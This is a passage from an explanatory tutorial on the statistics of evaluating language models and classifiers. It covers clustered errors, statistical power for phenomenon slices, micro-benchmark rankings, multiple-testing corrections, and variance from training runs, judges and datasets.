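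If every cluster has m items and the scores of two items in the same cluster have correlation ρ, the correction multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose the 200 out-of-domain pairs consist of 40 premises with five hypotheses each, and ρ is 0.3. The factor is 1.48, and the margin of the drop grows from 6.4 to 9.3 points. The drop is still clear, but the 30 negated pairs contain only six different premises. If two of these premises are unusually difficult for reasons unrelated to negation, they could account for much of the apparent effect of negation.

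The clustered formula also gives intervals that are too narrow when the test set is small. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the only method that worked at every size was a Bayesian model. It gave each cluster its own accuracy, which varied around an overall accuracy.

Agents that carry out tasks in many steps raise the same problem. In *TerraBench* (2026), which tests agents on data about the Earth, each task counts as one observation, however many tool calls the agent makes. Counting each call separately would make the test set look much larger than it is.

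### How large a slice has to be

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. By convention, researchers aim for at least 80%, with "detect" meaning that the 95% interval excludes zero. For a phenomenon, the smallest difference in accuracy that meets this standard is about

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · √(a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₀(1 − a₀)/n₀)

where n₁ items have the phenomenon and n₀ don't, and a₁ and a₀ are the accuracies on them. The 0.84 comes from the 80% standard. If accuracy without the phenomenon is 78%, the team needs approximately the following numbers of items:

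| True difference | Phenomenon in 15% of items | Phenomenon in 5% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 195 in a set of 1,300 | 178 in a set of 3,560 |
| 20 points | 54 in a set of 360 | 50 in a set of 1,000 |
| 30 points | 25 in a set of 167 | 23 in a set of 460 |

With only 30 negated pairs among 200, the team would have about a 20% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. If it did detect the difference, the estimate would be too large, because only observed differences of about 18 points or more would be significant. Those significant differences would average about 23 points, more than twice the true difference.

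*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) describes the same problem in comparisons between language models. Suppose a new model is 2 points better than an old one, and the two are both right or both wrong on 90% of items. With 500 test items, power is about 25%, and statistically significant results exaggerate the improvement by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

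Card and colleagues also estimated the smallest detectable improvements on tests in GLUE, a widely used collection of language tasks. On SST-2, which has 1,821 film-review sentences, a new model had to be about 1.0 point better than the best existing one for the test to detect the difference, but the improvements claimed in papers averaged 0.6 points. Many of these claims therefore rested on too few items, even though the comparisons could pair the two models' results on each item.

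Small drops between high scores take far more data to detect. By the formula, detecting a drop from 81% to 80% requires about 24,600 items in each of the two sets, and a drop from 98.1% to 98.0% requires about 300,000. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) estimates that a 0.1-point improvement needs 100 times as much data as a 1-point improvement. That factor follows from the tenfold smaller difference, but scores near 100% also vary less by chance, which reduces the factor to about 12 for the two drops above.

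Small test sets also limit what *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) can show. It examines whether fine-tuning on one kind of Arabic cultural knowledge helps with another, using test sets of 150 to 198 items. Nearly all the intervals for the change in accuracy include zero. The comparisons are paired, so their precision depends on the number of answers that change between the two models, which can be far smaller than the number of items.

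### Ranking models with ten questions

Some researchers shrink benchmarks to save computing time. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, studied how often a small selection of questions ranks two models in the same order as the full benchmark. They used the results of hundreds of models on four benchmarks, and selected questions at random and by methods that exploit patterns in other models' answers. They looked for the smallest accuracy gap between two models at which a selection got the order right at least 80% of the time.

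With 10 questions, no selection method could reliably rank two models that were 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On the older MMLU, ranking models reliably with 10 random questions required a gap of 20 points. With about 250 questions, random selection was roughly as good as the special selection methods on the three larger benchmarks, and gaps of 2 points or less were enough.

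This figure is consistent with the power calculations because getting the order right 80% of the time is a much weaker standard than getting a significant result 80% of the time. The first requires a true difference of 0.84 standard errors and the second requires 2.8, which takes about 11 times as many items for the same true difference. A selection of 250 questions can therefore be useful for choosing between two models without providing good evidence that the chosen one is better.

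Similar models are also harder to rank than varied ones. When Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models that all had 8 billion parameters, 51% of the pairs differed by at most 5 points, which is too little for a selection of 25 questions to rank them reliably. A team that compares several versions of one classifier on a small forum sample has much the same problem.

### Testing many phenomena

If a team runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on phenomena that have no effect on accuracy, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A correction for multiple testing makes the significance threshold stricter as the number of tests grows.

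Two common procedures start by sorting the p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the phenomenon had no effect. Holm's procedure compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. This limits the chance of any false finding to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the i-th smallest with 0.05 · i/m and counts every result up to the last one that passes as a finding. It limits the expected share of false findings among all findings to 5%, which suits a search for candidates that the team will test again.

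In this invented example, a team has tested ten phenomena, and the five not shown have p-values above 0.05.

| Phenomenon | p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long premise | 0.0001 | 0.0050 (passes) | 0.005 (passes) |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.0056 (passes) | 0.010 (passes) |
| Question | 0.011 | 0.0063 (fails) | 0.015 (passes) |
| Quotation | 0.012 | 0.0071 (fails) | 0.020 (passes) |
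| Number | 0.030 | 0.0083 (fails) | 0.025 (fails) |

Without a correction, the team would report all five. The count m has to include every test the team ran, including any it does not plan to report.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, shows that correcting for multiple comparisons can matter even with large test sets. A published table ranks nine language models by their scores on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and this gives 36 pairs of models to compare. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant, though by the formula for independent scores each would have been significant if tested alone. Chandrahas had to treat the scores as independent because results on individual questions weren't public. A paired analysis might have found more of the gaps significant.

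### Chance in items, training runs and datasets

A confidence interval based on test items reflects only the uncertainty from which items the team sampled. Retraining the model can also change its score, as it did with the BERT models on HANS, and labelling more items doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

A few training runs give only a rough estimate of that variation. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), which uses three runs, notes that the true standard deviation could be 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed one. If the observed standard deviation is 2 points, the true one could be anywhere from about 1 to 12.6 points. The study reports one interval for variation due to the choice of test items, with the trained models held fixed, and another for variation between training runs, with the test items held fixed.

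Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Miller divides the variance of an average score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to these varying answers:

variance = (variance between questions + variance within a question / K) / n

Here K is the number of times the model answers each question. In Miller's example of comparing two models on 198 questions, answering each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited repetition would reduce it only to about 6.6, because only more questions can reduce the first part.

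Whether to count the choice of questions as a source of uncertainty depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all questions of the same kind. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. A team that wants to know how well a classifier will do on future forum posts needs the second, which has a wider interval.

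When a test compares models with people, the choice of participants also adds random error. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, compares models with five people. Its best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but the 95% lower confidence bound was the 86th percentile. The small number of people contributed about as much to this uncertainty as the small number of questions.

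The choice of dataset is usually the hardest source of variation to measure, because even two thousand posts from one forum say nothing about how much accuracy varies between forums. The largest OPT model's scores on seven out-of-domain inference sets, for example, had a standard deviation of 14 points. Let τ be this standard deviation between sources. If a team tests n items from each of k randomly chosen sources, the standard error of the average accuracy across sources is about

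√(τ²/k + a(1 − a)/(kn))

With τ = 14 points and a = 72%, 800 items from one source give a standard error of 14.1 points. Using 200 items from each of four sources reduces it to 7.2 points with the same amount of labelling. The formula is only a guide, because researchers rarely choose datasets at random and several of the seven inference sets were built to be difficult. But it clearly shows that, for a claim about new sources in general, adding sources helps more than adding items.

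### Getting more from a small set

To test a claim about a phenomenon, the team can choose which items to label. Suppose it searches the new source for negated premises and labels 100 pairs with negation and 100 without, instead of 200 random pairs. If the accuracies are again 40% and 77.6%, the margin of error on the difference shrinks from 18.6 to 12.6 points. If the frequency of negation is known, its share of the drop becomes 5.6 ± 1.9 points instead of 5.6 ± 2.8.

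The plain average on this set would be 58.8%, which would make the drop look like 31 points. The team has to weight the two groups by their frequencies in the source:

accuracy = 0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 77.6 = 72%

A program that detects negation can estimate the 15% from thousands of unlabelled texts. Improving the estimate for negation makes the estimate of overall accuracy somewhat less precise, with a margin of 7.1 points instead of 6.2, because the set contains fewer ordinary pairs. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) uses the same principle to reduce the resources needed to test on a large dataset. It samples groups of items at different rates, weights them accordingly, and computes intervals that account for the sampling.

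Language models can score additional answers cheaply, but treating their judgements as correct adds an error that no ordinary interval includes. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a random subset with human labels to correct the judge. In its simplest form,

corrected accuracy = the judge's average on all items + the average of (human score − judge's score) on the subset

The gain depends on how closely the judge's scores correlate with the human ones. With a squared correlation of 0.4, adding the judge's scores makes 200 human-labelled posts about as informative as 300, so the team should not expect them to match 2,000.

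Choosing the hypotheses in advance takes no extra work and reduces the number of tests. If the team had named three phenomena before looking at the results, a smallest p-value of 0.011 would pass Holm's limit of 0.017. With ten phenomena, the p-value would have to be below 0.005. The team can still explore other phenomena, as long as it reports those findings as suggestions and counts those tests separately.

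A second set of pairs can then confirm a pattern found in the first. Splitting the existing 200 pairs in half would leave about 15 negated pairs in each half, enough to confirm only very large effects. It is more efficient to collect new pairs for the specific hypothesis, from different documents, half with the phenomenon and half without. To detect a 20-point difference, the team needs about 164 such pairs, compared with 360 in a random sample where 15% have the phenomenon. The team should estimate the effect from the new pairs alone, since the phenomenon stood out in the first set partly because its effect looked large there.
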